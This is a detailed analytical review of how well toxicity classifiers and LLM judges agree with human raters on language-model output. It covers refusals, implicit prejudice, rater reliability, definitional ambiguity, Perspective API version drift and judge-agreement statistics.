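Chat models often write text that mentions a stereotype in order to reject it. If a user asks for a joke about a minority's intelligence, the model may refuse by naming the stereotype and explaining why it is wrong. A classifier that reacts to the stereotype's vocabulary could rate this refusal as more toxic than a short reply that goes along with the request.

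HateBench can't be used to measure how often that happens, because Shen's team removed refusals, which made up 29% of the replies, before testing the classifiers. Becker and colleagues added newer models and had GPT-5-mini label the replies, but they also removed refusals. Two of the newer models, GPT-5-nano and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, each refused 83% of the time, so the benchmark leaves out their most common response to such prompts.

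The few hundred replies that remained from each of the two models included no hateful ones. People checked 100 replies per model by hand and agreed with every label. When no replies are hateful, every flag is a false alarm and precision is zero, however rarely the classifier errs. A score that rewards finding hateful text has to fall when there is none, so a lower score alone does not support Becker and colleagues' claim that classifiers perform worse on newer models, including GPT-5. The useful measure for these models is the share of harmless replies that a classifier flags, which the paper does not report separately for each model.

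### Prejudice in civil language

In online comments, abuse and abusive vocabulary usually occur together, but a language model can easily write abuse without insults or swearwords. For example, it can write a calm, grammatical paragraph arguing that some ethnic group is unfit for responsible work. A classifier that relies on vocabulary has few cues for detecting such text.

*ToxiGen* (2022) used GPT-3 to generate more than 274,000 sentences about 13 minority groups, with about as many harmless sentences as toxic ones for each group. Most of the toxic sentences are implicit, meaning they express prejudice without slurs. In a study of part of the collection, people took 90.5% of the generated sentences for human writing, so clumsy phrasing does not reveal that the prejudice was generated. This figure does not measure how toxic the sentences were.

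The team also trained existing hate classifiers further on these sentences, which improved the classifiers' results on three collections of human-written text. This suggests that the new sentences supplied something the classifiers had lacked. It is only indirect evidence about misses, because additional training data can help for other reasons, and better results on human-written text do not show how many generated sentences the classifiers had missed.

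In HateBench, Perspective caught 87% of the hateful texts, and its overall F1 score was higher on generated text (0.82) than on people's posts (0.68), so text is not hard to classify merely because a machine wrote it. But three of the six prompts asked for negative statements about a group, and 91% of the hateful texts came from jailbroken models. Text produced this way tends to be blunt, and high recall on blunt hostility doesn't extend to civil hostility.

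A newer benchmark, SoftHateBench, focuses on hostile arguments that stay within the rules of online platforms. According to Becker and colleagues, many systems that recognise explicit hate fail on the benchmark's subtler versions. Hartmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion from earlier audits of Perspective, and explain that a reader often needs background knowledge to recognise implicit hate. In the 2022 study by Si and colleagues, for example, Perspective missed a chatbot's statement that it did not know any successful Black person. Each word in the statement is harmless, and the reader has to infer the generalisation about Black people.

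Classifiers also miss abuse when they don't recognise the abusive word. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Current language models write in dozens of languages, while Perspective covers 18 and Detoxify seven. A low average score for a model's Hindi output could therefore mean that the output is polite or that the classifier recognises few Hindi insults, and only Hindi speakers could tell which.

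### Replies that agree with an offensive remark

A chatbot that answers an insult to women with "I couldn't agree more" endorses the insult, but a classifier that receives only the answer cannot detect this.

*Just Say No* (2021) measured how often such agreement occurs. The researchers took 2,000 Reddit conversations and had two dialogue models write further replies. Crowd workers then labelled whether each contribution contained offensive language and whether it agreed with what came before. Reddit users agreed much more often with offensive remarks than with inoffensive ones. The dialogue models had also learned to agree more often when the context was offensive.

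The measurement problem does not depend on a model's age, although these models are old and developers have since trained chat models to object to abuse. Suppose two chatbots receive the same insult about women. One replies "Exactly", and the other replies "That is a stupid, sexist thing to say". Only the second reply contains words that often occur in toxic comments, so a classifier scoring replies alone would probably rate the chatbot that objected as more toxic. If it scored the insult together with each reply, both scores might be high, and the difference between the chatbots could disappear.

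The first dialogue models improved somewhat when the researchers trained them further on safe and neutral responses. A classifier trained on web comments could have failed to detect any of that improvement, because the change was in which statements the responses agreed with, and their wording may have been harmless all along.

Users' messages to chatbots are also hard to classify. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) built the *ToxicChat* benchmark from real questions that people had sent to an open chatbot. Classifiers trained on existing toxicity datasets performed poorly on it, which the researchers attribute to the difference between such requests and social media posts. People seldom insult a chatbot the way they insult another commenter, but they may politely ask it to write something abusive without using abusive words themselves.

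ToxicChat covers text that people wrote, so it does not measure errors on a model's replies. It does show that a change of setting can be enough to make classifiers miss toxic text, even when a human wrote it. These misses also matter for generated text because developers who want to know which requests lead to toxic replies often score the requests too, and a classifier that misses toxic requests will make the replies seem unprovoked.

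### A model tuned on a misogynist forum

A classifier that misses a certain kind of text may also fail to show that one model writes more of it than another. *Measuring Misogyny in Natural Language Generation* (2023) tested this with two forums on Reddit. Men on r/Incels, which Reddit banned in 2017, blamed women for their loneliness in openly misogynist terms. Members of r/ForeverAlone discussed similar experiences with much less hostility, and women took part too. Earlier research in which people read and analysed the posts had established this difference.

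The researchers trained two copies of Pythia, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. After removing short and duplicate posts, they trained one copy on about 16,000 posts from r/Incels and the other on about 51,000 from r/ForeverAlone. They then gave both copies and the original model the prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They scored continuations of up to 20 tokens with Detoxify's multilingual model and with a nine-category misogyny lexicon that feminist scholars had compiled for research on such forums.

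The table shows whether each tuned model did better or worse than the original.

| Model tuned on | Detoxify, highest score per prompt | Detoxify, share of continuations flagged | Misogyny lexicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/Incels | Better | Worse | Worse |
| r/ForeverAlone | Worse | Worse | Better |

Detoxify's scores supported contradictory conclusions about the model tuned on a notoriously misogynist forum. The model was less toxic than before tuning when measured by the highest score per prompt, but more toxic when measured by the share of continuations flagged. It was also more toxic than the r/ForeverAlone model by the second measure. The lexicon ranked the two tuned models as earlier research would predict.

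The two Detoxify measures can contradict each other because they capture different things. A model that had learned the narrower style of one forum might write mildly hostile text more often and extreme text less often, which would raise the share flagged but lower the maximum. A researcher who reported only the maximum would still have drawn the wrong conclusion about r/Incels.

The lexicon also had an advantage because it came from research on the same family of forums, so it was likely to contain their jargon. It counts words regardless of meaning, so it would also count a text that used the same terms to criticise misogyny. The researchers describe their results as preliminary and had not yet had people read the generated text. We therefore know that Detoxify's scores did not clearly reflect a known difference between the two forums, but not which continuations it misjudged. Twenty tokens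 may also have been too few for the difference to appear in most continuations.

### Why studies under-count misses

Published examples of false alarms far outnumber those of misses, but this doesn't mean that false alarms are more common. Researchers usually find errors by reading the highest-scoring texts, which can only be correct detections or false alarms. Misses are among the low-scoring texts, which are far more numerous and mostly harmless, so finding a miss takes a lot of reading.

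Suppose 97% of a model's texts score low and 2% of those are toxic, while 60% of the remaining 3% are toxic. Just over half of the toxic texts would then have low scores.

| Per 10,000 texts | Low score | High score | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |
| Toxic | 194 | 180 | 374 |

The classifier misses 194 of 374 toxic texts, or 52%. A researcher who reads all 300 high-scoring texts will find 120 false alarms, which puts precision at 60%, but none of the misses. Someone who reads a few low-scoring texts at random will probably conclude, correctly, that the classifier is almost always right about them, since 98% are harmless.

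Checking a small sample of low-scoring texts doesn't solve the problem. If people read 100 of them and found nothing toxic, almost 3% of all low-scoring texts could still be toxic, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no toxic text about 5% of the time. The classifier would then miss about 290 toxic texts per 10,000 and catch 180, so it would miss about three-fifths of all toxic text.

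Larger samples reduce the uncertainty slowly. If people read 300 low-scoring texts and found six toxic ones, the 95% interval for the toxic share would run from about 0.7% to 4.3%. The share of toxic text that the classifier misses could then be between just under 30% and 70%. By contrast, 300 labels on high-scoring texts would be enough to estimate precision to within about six percentage points.

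Welbl and colleagues did include low-scoring texts, planning 210 below 0.5 for each version of their model. If 2% of those were toxic, each set would contain about four toxic texts. That was enough for a rough estimate of average toxicity, but too few to find out what the misses had in common. HateBench avoided this problem by reading every reply, whatever its score. This was practical because about a third of the replies were hateful, but that high share also means the recall figure may not apply to ordinary output.

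A second classifier trained on similar comments does not help much, since it will tend to miss the same texts. Searching the low-scoring texts where misses are likely works better. Suppose that 5% of the low-scoring texts in the example mention an identity group, and that these 485 texts contain 150 of the 194 misses. People who read 100 of them would find about 31 toxic texts, compared with two in a random sample of 100 low-scoring texts. To estimate how many toxic texts were missed overall, they would also need to sample the other 9,215 texts, where only about one in 200 is toxic, and weight the two results by group size.

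This works for civil prejudice because such texts usually name their target. It would not find a reply such as "I couldn't agree more", which could appear in any conversation. To find replies like that, researchers would have to select them by the preceding offensive remark and show raters both.

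## How much of the disagreement comes from the raters and the definition of toxicity?

A classifier may disagree with human raters because it is wrong, but raters also disagree with one another and may have used a different definition of toxicity from the people who labelled the training comments. Some disagreement would therefore remain even if the model-written text resembled those comments.

Wulczyn and colleagues, for example, tested their classifier of personal attacks on the same kind of Wikipedia comments it had learned from. They chose a threshold at which false alarms and misses were equally common. Precision and recall on randomly drawn comments were then both 0.63, so more than a third of the flags were still wrong. Attacks were so rare that this happened even though the classifier flagged only 0.34% of the harmless comments.

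### How far raters agree

Welbl and colleagues measured agreement on generated text with Krippendorff's alpha, counting "Not Sure" as halfway between harmless and toxic. Alpha was 0.49 for the standard model and 0.48 across all eight versions, seven of which were detoxified. If raters had found detoxified text much harder to judge, the overall figure should have been clearly lower. Declining agreement among raters therefore probably doesn't explain why Perspective's scores correlate less with their ratings after detoxification. The check is imperfect because pooling versions that differ in toxicity raises alpha somewhat.

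Raters of comments agree about as much. Wulczyn's raters reached 0.45. Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025), in *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, had students relabel 1,983 comments from Jigsaw's Wikipedia collection and found agreement of 0.57. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites two lower values, an alpha of 0.38 among researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.25 for tweets on a four-point toxicity scale.

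The mix of texts affects these figures, because chance-corrected measures tend to fall when toxic texts are rare. Pachinger's team selected comments from a pool with equal numbers of toxic and harmless ones, while fewer than 12% of Wulczyn's comments were attacks. Still, the value for generated text is well within the range for comments.

### The ceiling set by noisy ratings

An alpha of 0.49 limits how well any classifier can match the ratings. Suppose each text has a true value T, the share of all possible raters who would call it toxic. One rater's answer, scored 0 or 1, equals T plus an error that depends on who happened to rate the text. Let V be the variance of T across texts and E the variance of the errors. If the errors are independent, the correlation between two raters' answers is

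r = V / (V + E).

Averaging k raters leaves V unchanged and divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the average, meaning the share of its variance that comes from T, is therefore

R = V / (V + E/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

A perfect classifier would output T itself. The covariance between T and the average rating is V, so their correlation is V / √(V × (V + E/k)), which equals √R. Taking alpha as an estimate of r gives these values:

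| Raters per text | Reliability of the average | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Most of Welbl's texts probably had three raters, the minimum, so even a perfect classifier could have reached a correlation of only about 0.86. Dividing by that maximum to correct for rater noise raises Perspective's correlation from 0.49 to about 0.57 and the BERT classifier's from 0.59 to about 0.68.

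This correction is rough. Alpha is close to the correlation between two raters when answers are yes or no, but Welbl's team reported Spearman correlations, which use ranks. When most texts are harmless, their ratings tie at zero, and a single vote of "toxic" can move a text past hundreds of others, which the formula does not account for.

Wulczyn's team measured how well different groups of raters agree. They collected 20 labels for each of 8,000 comments, split the raters at random into groups and compared the groups' averages. The Spearman correlation was 0.71 between two groups of ten, and 0.65 between a group of three and a group of ten. In theory, the correlation should equal the square root of the product of the two groups' reliabilities. With an alpha of 0.45, that is 0.89 for ten against ten and 0.80 for three against ten, so the measured rank correlations were about a fifth lower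 than predicted.

On Wikipedia comments, even the pooled judgement of ten people had a correlation of only 0.65 with a three-person average. Welbl's sample probably contained more toxic text and fewer ties, so the highest possible correlation there should be between 0.65 and 0.86. Perspective reached between 57% and 75% of that maximum. Because the sample had only 300 items, Perspective's true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.40 to 0.57, but even 0.57 is below the lower estimate of the maximum, 0.65.

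Rater noise alone therefore does not explain the gap on generated text. It explains much more of the gap on comments, where Wulczyn's classifier scored 0.66 and ten human raters scored 0.71. The two results are not directly comparable, because the classifiers and the questions differed. Still, Perspective had a good deal of room to improve on Welbl's continuations, while Wulczyn's classifier had little left on the kind of comments it was trained on.

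### Disagreement that more raters would not remove

The formula treats disagreement as random error that averages out, like raters sometimes pressing the wrong button. To find the actual causes, Pachinger's team read 60 comments that three annotators had called toxic and two had not. In 46 of them, the answer depended on a subjective judgement, usually about whether a borderline remark was an insult. Twelve were hostile toward something other than a person, such as one that called someone's edits ridiculous. The researchers thought only 11 had a definite answer, seven of them toxic and four harmless.

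*ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments in context, reports similar results. Its annotators chose identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After the researchers corrected errors and counted different answers as agreement when the annotators accepted them as equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most remaining disagreements were subjective, usually because people understood the comment differently.

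Adding raters makes the average rating more precise, but only for the kind of people who did the rating. Kumar and colleagues estimated how the odds that someone would call a random comment at least moderately toxic varied with personal characteristics, holding the other characteristics constant. The odds were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, and 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant. They were 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who had not, but only 0.78 times as high for people who had seen others targeted as for those who had not.

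Such differences matter most for borderline texts. Suppose each participant who is not LGBTQ+ has a 50% chance of calling a comment toxic. Multiplying the odds by 1.64 gives a 62% chance for LGBTQ+ participants. The chance that most of a panel of five independent raters will call the comment toxic is then 50% if none are LGBTQ+ and 72% if all are. A high classifier score for that comment could therefore count as a correct detection with one panel and a false alarm with the other.

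Welbl's team used contractors from Google's internal labelling service. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw did not document the demographics of Perspective's annotators. If one group was stricter about every kind of text, the number of false alarms could change while the ranking of texts stayed much the same. If the groups differed mainly about certain kinds of text, such as profanity, the correlation would fall too.

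Kumar's team also tested whether a threshold for each person would help Perspective predict which comments that person wanted to filter out. Average accuracy rose from 0.37 with one threshold for everyone to 0.68 with personal thresholds. Separate thresholds for demographic groups reached at most 0.44.

These figures make personal differences look more important than they were. The common threshold maximised the F1 score, which in this sample meant flagging nearly every comment. Its precision (0.35) and accuracy imply that participants wanted to filter about a third of the comments, so a program that flagged nothing would have been right about 66% of the time. Personal thresholds were barely more accurate than that, even though the team seems to have fitted and tested them on the same comments. A personal threshold can adjust only for how strict someone is in general, so it can't help a person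 who minds prejudice more than swearing.

### High scores on comments that people wrote

In the same study, Kumar's team tested Perspective on text written entirely by people. They collected 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan and had five participants rate each one on a scale from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic". A comment counted as toxic if its median rating was at least "Moderately toxic".

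The table shows the share of toxic comments in several score bands, calculated from the team's reported accuracy. The last column gives the root mean square difference between Perspective's score and the average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Perspective score | Share judged toxic | Typical difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 2% | 0.12 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 7% | 0.18 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 15% | 0.30 |
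| 0.6 to 0.7 | 24% | 0.42 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 37% | 0.55 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 51% | 0.55 |

The raters disagreed with Perspective more as its scores rose, and about half of the comments in the top band were false alarms by the team's criterion. (The paper gives both 51% and 45% for the raters' agreement with Perspective in this band.) Raters did not find these comments unusually hard to judge. In a pilot with 800 comments, agreement among raters was lowest (65%) for scores of 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.8, and rose to 80% for scores above 0.9.

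Part of the divergence comes from how the team compared Perspective's scores with the raters' judgements. Perspective's score predicts whether people find a comment toxic, while the rating scale measures how toxic they find it. If everyone called a comment "Moderately toxic", its rescaled rating would be 0.5, so a score of 0.95 would count as an error of 0.45 even though Perspective and the raters all considered it toxic. The share judged toxic avoids this problem but depends on a strict cut-off. A comment that most people found "Slightly toxic" counted as harmless, and a looser cut-off would reclassify some of the false alarms as correct detections.

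Perspective also made real errors. The researchers read the 100 comments it had overrated most and found that 82 contained profanity that participants did not consider toxic. One enthusiastic compliment that began with a swearword scored 0.83, although every rater found it harmless. Of the 100 comments it had underrated most, 39 attacked women, LGBTQ+ people or minorities. Overrating friendly swearing and missing prejudice are also typical errors on generated text, but since they occur on comments too, the change to generated text did not necessarily cause them.

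People wrote Kumar's comments, so machine authorship can't explain why Perspective disagreed with the raters. Distribution shift could still be a cause, because Perspective learned largely from Wikipedia and news sites. Perspective's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.39, but this isn't comparable with Welbl's 0.49 because Kumar's team deliberately included more comments from score bands where raters disagreed, and used a different kind of correlation and a finer rating scale.

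### A different question for the raters

People who label training comments usually judge the whole comment, but Welbl's raters judged only what a continuation added to its prompt. In one example from their instructions, the prompt calls an invented people poor and stupid, and the continuation praises their folk songs. Raters were supposed to rate that continuation as harmless.

To look for false alarms, Welbl's team used Perspective's score for the continuation alone. Because that score and the raters' judgments measured different things, they could disagree even if both were reasonable.

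Context also changes how people judge human-written comments. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that people judged a higher proportion of samples toxic when they had context. We can't tell how much context affected the ratings of Welbl's continuations, or in which direction, because raters were also told to disregard toxicity already in the prompt. Researchers could measure the effect by having people rate the same continuations with and without their prompts.

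Perspective's definition is also hard to apply to text that isn't part of a discussion, because raters have to imagine a discussion that someone might leave. Raters also have no author to consider, and Welbl and colleagues point out that an author's reputation can change what a paragraph means. A frank description of sex might be fine in a health leaflet but drive someone out of a conversation with strangers. Two raters who imagine these two settings will disagree without either making a mistake.

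Raters were told to choose "I'm not sure" when in doubt, but did so in only about 1% of cases. Most of their uncertainty must therefore have shown up as conflicting verdicts, which lower alpha more than an answer halfway between the two would.

### Cases the instructions left open

Welbl's raters often could not tell which rule to apply. The instructions did not specify whether a neutral report about war or crime should count as toxic because its subject is upsetting. They were equally unclear about satire, discriminatory political opinions, rudeness towards Nazis, reclaimed slurs used by an unknown author or a language model, and sexual content such as an educational article. Raters also had to judge text that only partly made sense.

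Three examples from the paper show what happened. The last column gives the average without the "Not Sure" answers.

| Text | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A complaint that asks whether a politicians' slogan is idiotic | 2 not toxic, 1 toxic | 0.33 |
| A sarcastic call for lenient sentences for rape | 3 not toxic, 3 not sure, 1 very toxic | 0.25 |
| A report of a man killed by a motorbike | 3 not toxic, 2 not sure, 2 toxic | 0.40 |

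The news report has the highest average rating although it insults nobody. If the instructions had told raters to count only disrespect, its average would presumably have been close to zero. A classifier that scored the report 0.05 would look too lenient, but the difference would arise because the instructions lacked that rule. An average such as 0.40 can result from mildly offensive text or from raters applying different rules, and a correlation cannot distinguish the two.

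Quoted abuse is another unclear case, in comments as well as in generated text. It appeared in five of the 60 comments that had split raters and that Pachinger's team read. Wulczyn's team gave raters a separate option for attacks that a comment reported or quoted, but did not use the distinction in its study, so quoted attacks apparently counted as attacks. If a classifier trained on those answers flagged a quotation, it would be matching its labels, even if someone checking generated text called the flag a false alarm.

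Welbl and colleagues expect that clearer rules would make raters agree more with each other, but such rules might not make raters agree more with Perspective. If raters were told that quoting abuse to condemn it is harmless, they would label such text harmless more consistently, and a classifier trained under a different rule would match their ratings less well.

### Did the labels ever match the definition?

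Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective's labels never matched its published definition, even for comments. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but the labelling rules accepted either condition. Annotators could therefore have labelled a friendly remark toxic because it contained a swearword, which might be rude, even if the remark was unlikely to drive anyone away and so didn't meet the definition.

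The wording makes this interpretation plausible but doesn't settle it. Welbl's instructions, which closely follow Jigsaw's, describe toxic text as rude, disrespectful, unreasonable "or otherwise" somewhat likely to make a user leave. This could mean that rudeness alone makes text toxic, or that text is toxic only if it is likely to make a user leave, with rudeness as one possible reason. Annotators could have read it either way, so their labels may mix the two standards. More training on the same labels would not correct false alarms caused by the looser standard.

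Hartmann's team also disputes that toxicity makes people leave, citing a 2025 experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent on them. This is strong evidence against treating toxicity as something that lowers engagement in general, but weaker evidence against a definition about making *someone* leave, because an insult can drive off its target while attracting onlookers. Raters therefore need to know whose reaction to predict, which the definition does not specify.

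People also differ in what they mean by "toxic". When Kumar's team asked people in a pilot what they look for in a toxic comment, about 60% mentioned insults or demeaning language, a third mentioned attacks on identity, 19% mentioned profanity, and about 10% mentioned comments that were off-topic or not constructive. In the main study, when all five raters found a comment toxic, they chose identical categories, such as insult or threat, only 0.4% of the time.

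A loose definition can still produce a useful ranking. In Kumar's data, the share of comments judged toxic rose from 2% in the lowest score band to 51% in the highest, so reviewing high-scoring comments would find far more toxic ones than reviewing a random sample. Pachinger's team used a narrower definition, which required an insult or incitement to hate or violence and treated vulgarity separately. Its annotators, mostly from Eastern Europe, still broadly agreed with Jigsaw's labels, even though the team had left out the most severe comments, which should be the easiest to agree on. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their critique may not fully reflect cases where Perspective worked well.

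This defence works best when texts differ so widely in toxicity that almost any reasonable definition would rank them in the same order. It is much weaker when the ranking depends on the definition. Suppose one chatbot swears cheerfully at its users and another politely tells them that their ethnic group is unfit for responsible work. The chatbot that swears may rank as more toxic if rudeness is enough to count as toxicity, but the polite one should probably rank higher if the test is whether someone would leave the conversation.

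## Do newer classifiers and language-model judges agree better with human raters?

Most of the human ratings discussed so far were used to test versions of Perspective that Jigsaw has since replaced. Several recent studies instead use an LLM judge, a general language model instructed to rate a text's toxicity. Newer tools probably agree better with people on generated text, but the evidence is limited because few studies have scored the same human-rated texts with both an old tool and a new one.

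### How much Perspective changed

Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the changes by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts. They report a 49% fall in toxic prompts, but their counts, 21,744 in 2020 and 11,676 in February 2023, give a fall of about 46%.

Scores for whole sentences also fell. In 2020, each quarter of Perspective's scale held 25,000 sentences, but by 2023 the top quarter held only 5,228 and the bottom quarter held 48,600.

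The later version seems to have corrected some false alarms and some misses. Pozzobon and colleagues found that the prompts whose scores fell most included some with foreign names and places, and some with technical words such as "IoT" and "Bitcoin". The prompts whose scores rose most mostly contained slurs. But these are the most extreme cases out of about 100,000 prompts, and nobody collected new human ratings of the rest, so we don't know whether the typical score became more accurate.

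The team also rescored output from the 37 models in HELM in April 2023. HELM adds models over time and had kept each model's original scores, so its comparisons mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. The table shows the share of continuations flagged as toxic for four of the models, with the least toxic model ranked first.

| Model | Share flagged, original | Share flagged, rescored | Rank, original | Rank, rescored |
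|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 0.107 | 0.090 | 35 | 23 |
| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 0.104 | 0.095 | 32 | 27 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 31 | 34 |
| Anthropic's model | 0.093 | 0.095 | 26 | 31 |

Rescoring changed the share for only 13 models but led to 24 changes in rank, because a model that moves up pushes others down. For example, text-davinci-002 fell three places although its own share stayed the same.

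Many of these models were nearly tied to begin with. HELM used at most 5,000 continuations for each figure, so chance alone would typically shift a share near 0.10 by about 0.004 or more. A gap of 0.002 between two models is therefore not good evidence that one is more toxic. The fall for text-curie-001, however, must come from the classifier, because both figures are based on the same texts.

Comparisons of detoxification methods had the same problem. The UDDIA paper, published in late 2022, reported an expected maximum toxicity of 0.332 for its method. Pozzobon's team rescored the same continuations a few months later and got 0.236. The UDDIA paper had copied the scores of competing methods from a 2021 paper instead of rescoring their output. After the team rescored everything, UDDIA looked worse relative to the other methods than in the original comparison.

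Researchers can also mix versions within a single test by scoring new continuations with the newer version but keeping the 2020 labels for the prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this makes models look less toxic, especially on toxic prompts. This is probably because the old "toxic" group includes thousands of prompts that the newer version classifies as harmless, and these lead to milder continuations.

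### Why old agreement figures don't carry over

A correlation with human raters describes one version of a classifier on one set of texts. Even a small update can change it a good deal. Let A be the version of Perspective that Welbl and colleagues tested in 2021, B a later version, and H the average human rating. If we know the correlation of A with the ratings, r(A,H), and the correlation between the two versions, r(A,B), then r(B,H) must lie within

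r(A,B) × r(A,H) ± √[(1 − r(A,B)²) × (1 − r(A,H)²)].

The standard model's correlation with the human raters, r(A,H), was 0.49. If the two versions had a correlation of 0.9 with each other on the same continuations, the update would look minor, but the formula would give 0.44 ± 0.38 for the later version's correlation with the raters, a range of 0.06 to 0.82. Values near either end are unlikely, but the only way to narrow the range is to score the rated continuations again with the later version.

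Specific errors may also have changed. Perspective may no longer flag a beer for its "spiciness", or it may have a new weakness that nobody has noticed. Users could not rely on Jigsaw's announcements to track such changes. According to Pozzobon and colleagues, Jigsaw ran a mailing group for updates but warned that it could not announce every one and that scores might change without notice. A study that reports agreement with Perspective therefore needs to state when the scores were collected.

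### What remains after Perspective closes

Jigsaw plans to close Perspective API on 31 December 2026 and says there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. It offers no help with moving to another service. It stopped accepting access requests after February 2026, so researchers who had not applied by then can no longer run their own tests with the tool.

The 5.9 million scores that Hartmann and colleagues archived come from 77 datasets. Perspective failed to score about 4% of the texts they sent, most of them in languages it doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. For each text, the archive gives Perspective's scores for toxicity and five other attributes, along with the time of the request. It leaves out the texts, so users have to match its record numbers to the original datasets. Some of those texts may disappear as platforms delete posts.

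People can still rate any text in the archive and compare their ratings with Perspective's final scores. RealToxicityPrompts is especially useful because it now has scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026. Even after the service closes, researchers could have people rate a few hundred of its prompts and check whether Perspective's scores moved closer to human judgement over time. However, the result would not establish whether the same is true for generated text, because people wrote the prompts and much of the rest of the archive, including Civil Comments, which makes up about a third of it.

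Nobody will be able to get Perspective scores for new text, including the output of any model released after 2026, or for old text edited to find the cause of a false alarm. Some questions already cannot be answered from the archive, such as whether Jigsaw updated the model while the team was collecting scores, because Perspective never reported a version number.

Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its models and the instructions it gave annotators, which could fill some of these gaps. They also looked at possible successors, including Detoxify, OpenAI's moderation service and guard models such as Llama Guard, and concluded that none offers both repeatable results and a clear statement of what it measures. Detoxify's weights do stay fixed, so an agreement figure for one of its models remains valid for the same kind of text, but the model also keeps making the same errors.

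### Training on rated output

Further training on labelled generated text should help with distribution shift, but the gains from ToxiGen were on human-written text.

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* includes a more direct test. Twenty systems rewrote 100 toxic sentences in each of nine languages to make them polite. Native speakers saw each original and its rewrite in no fixed order and chose the more toxic of the two or answered that neither was more toxic. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, on the ratings for 14 of the systems and tested it on rewrites by the other six.

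The trained model had the highest correlation with human toxicity judgements in five of the nine languages: Amharic, Chinese, English, German and Ukrainian. The comparison included much larger general models, such as a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, and a metric based on a conventional toxicity classifier. So a fairly small model with suitable training can match human judgements better than a large model without it.

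The test may exaggerate the benefit, though. The researchers held back some systems for testing, but every system had rewritten the same 100 sentences in each language, so the model had already seen ratings for other rewrites of the test sentences. If it learned which sentences usually stay offensive and which are easy to fix, it could predict some verdicts without judging the new wording. A stricter test would hold back some of the original sentences too.

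Rewrites of toxic sentences also resemble online comments more than most generated text does, so good results on them don't guarantee good results on recipes, stories or long chat answers.

The test also doesn't show whether the extra training made the model worse at judging ordinary comments. A network trained on new labels can lose some of what it learned before, particularly if raters followed different rules the second time. A developer who wants to use one classifier for both human comments and generated text should test it on each, before and after the extra training, to see whether it improved on one but got worse on the other.

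### How LLM judges compare with people

Early LLM judges agreed with people only moderately, even on human-written text. *Watch Your Language* (2023) asked models to rate the toxicity of online comments from 1 to 10 and compared the results with the median of five human ratings. The Pearson correlation was 0.60 for GPT-3.5, 0.61 for GPT-4 and 0.50 for Gemini Pro. Like older classifiers, GPT-4 mistakenly reacted to untargeted offensive language and missed implicit hate.

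*How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of X posts about immigration, reports higher correlations with human ratings than the 2023 study, of 0.77 for GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and 0.72 for a model from Google's Gemma family. The two studies used different texts and rating scales, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from better models. The 2025 study used Gemma for its full analysis because the OpenAI model would have cost nearly ten times as much.

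Three studies from 2025 and 2026 used LLM judges to label model output and compared their labels with human ones. The first, *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025), comes from Singapore. It gave six language models hateful statements in English, Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, the local form of English. In two of the tests, the models had to reply to the statement or turn it into a tweet. GPT-4o-mini then labelled every result as hateful or not. Its labels matched human labels for 93.25% of a random sample of 400 texts.

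### When 93% agreement is a poor result

GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human labels on 93.25% of the 400 texts, or all but 27. If only 5% of the texts were hateful, always answering "not hateful" would have produced higher agreement, at 95%.

The next table shows how much the interpretation can change, assuming GPT-4o-mini and the human raters called the same share of texts hateful.

| Share of texts that are hateful | Agreement from always answering "not hateful" | Cohen's kappa if agreement is 93.25% |
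|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.63 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.87 |

Two judges that make the same number of errors can also differ greatly in usefulness. If 5% of the 400 texts were hateful, there would be 20 hateful texts and 380 harmless ones. A judge that made 27 errors might miss all 20 hateful texts and wrongly flag seven harmless ones, which would make it useless. Another might catch all 20 and wrongly flag 27 harmless ones, giving it a precision of 43%. Both would agree with people on 93.25% of the texts.

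Hu and colleagues give neither kappa nor the share of hateful texts in the sample, which could be low or high. When the models replied to hateful statements without examples to imitate, GPT-4o-mini labelled fewer than 10% of replies hateful for all but one combination of model and language. For tweets, it labelled up to 75% hateful. The team describes the sample as instances from its dataset, so the sample may include some of the hateful statements that people had prepared as input. If most of the 400 texts were hateful, a judge could score well by answering "hateful" every time.

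The team's main results offer some better evidence about false alarms. Two of the six models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, each replied to 2,563 hateful statements in English. The judge labelled none of these replies hateful, so it made no false alarms on them. This is reassuring because counterspeech can easily set off a classifier that relies on vocabulary. However, the judge could have missed a hateful reply. The judge was also GPT-4o-mini, so half of the replies it assessed were its own.

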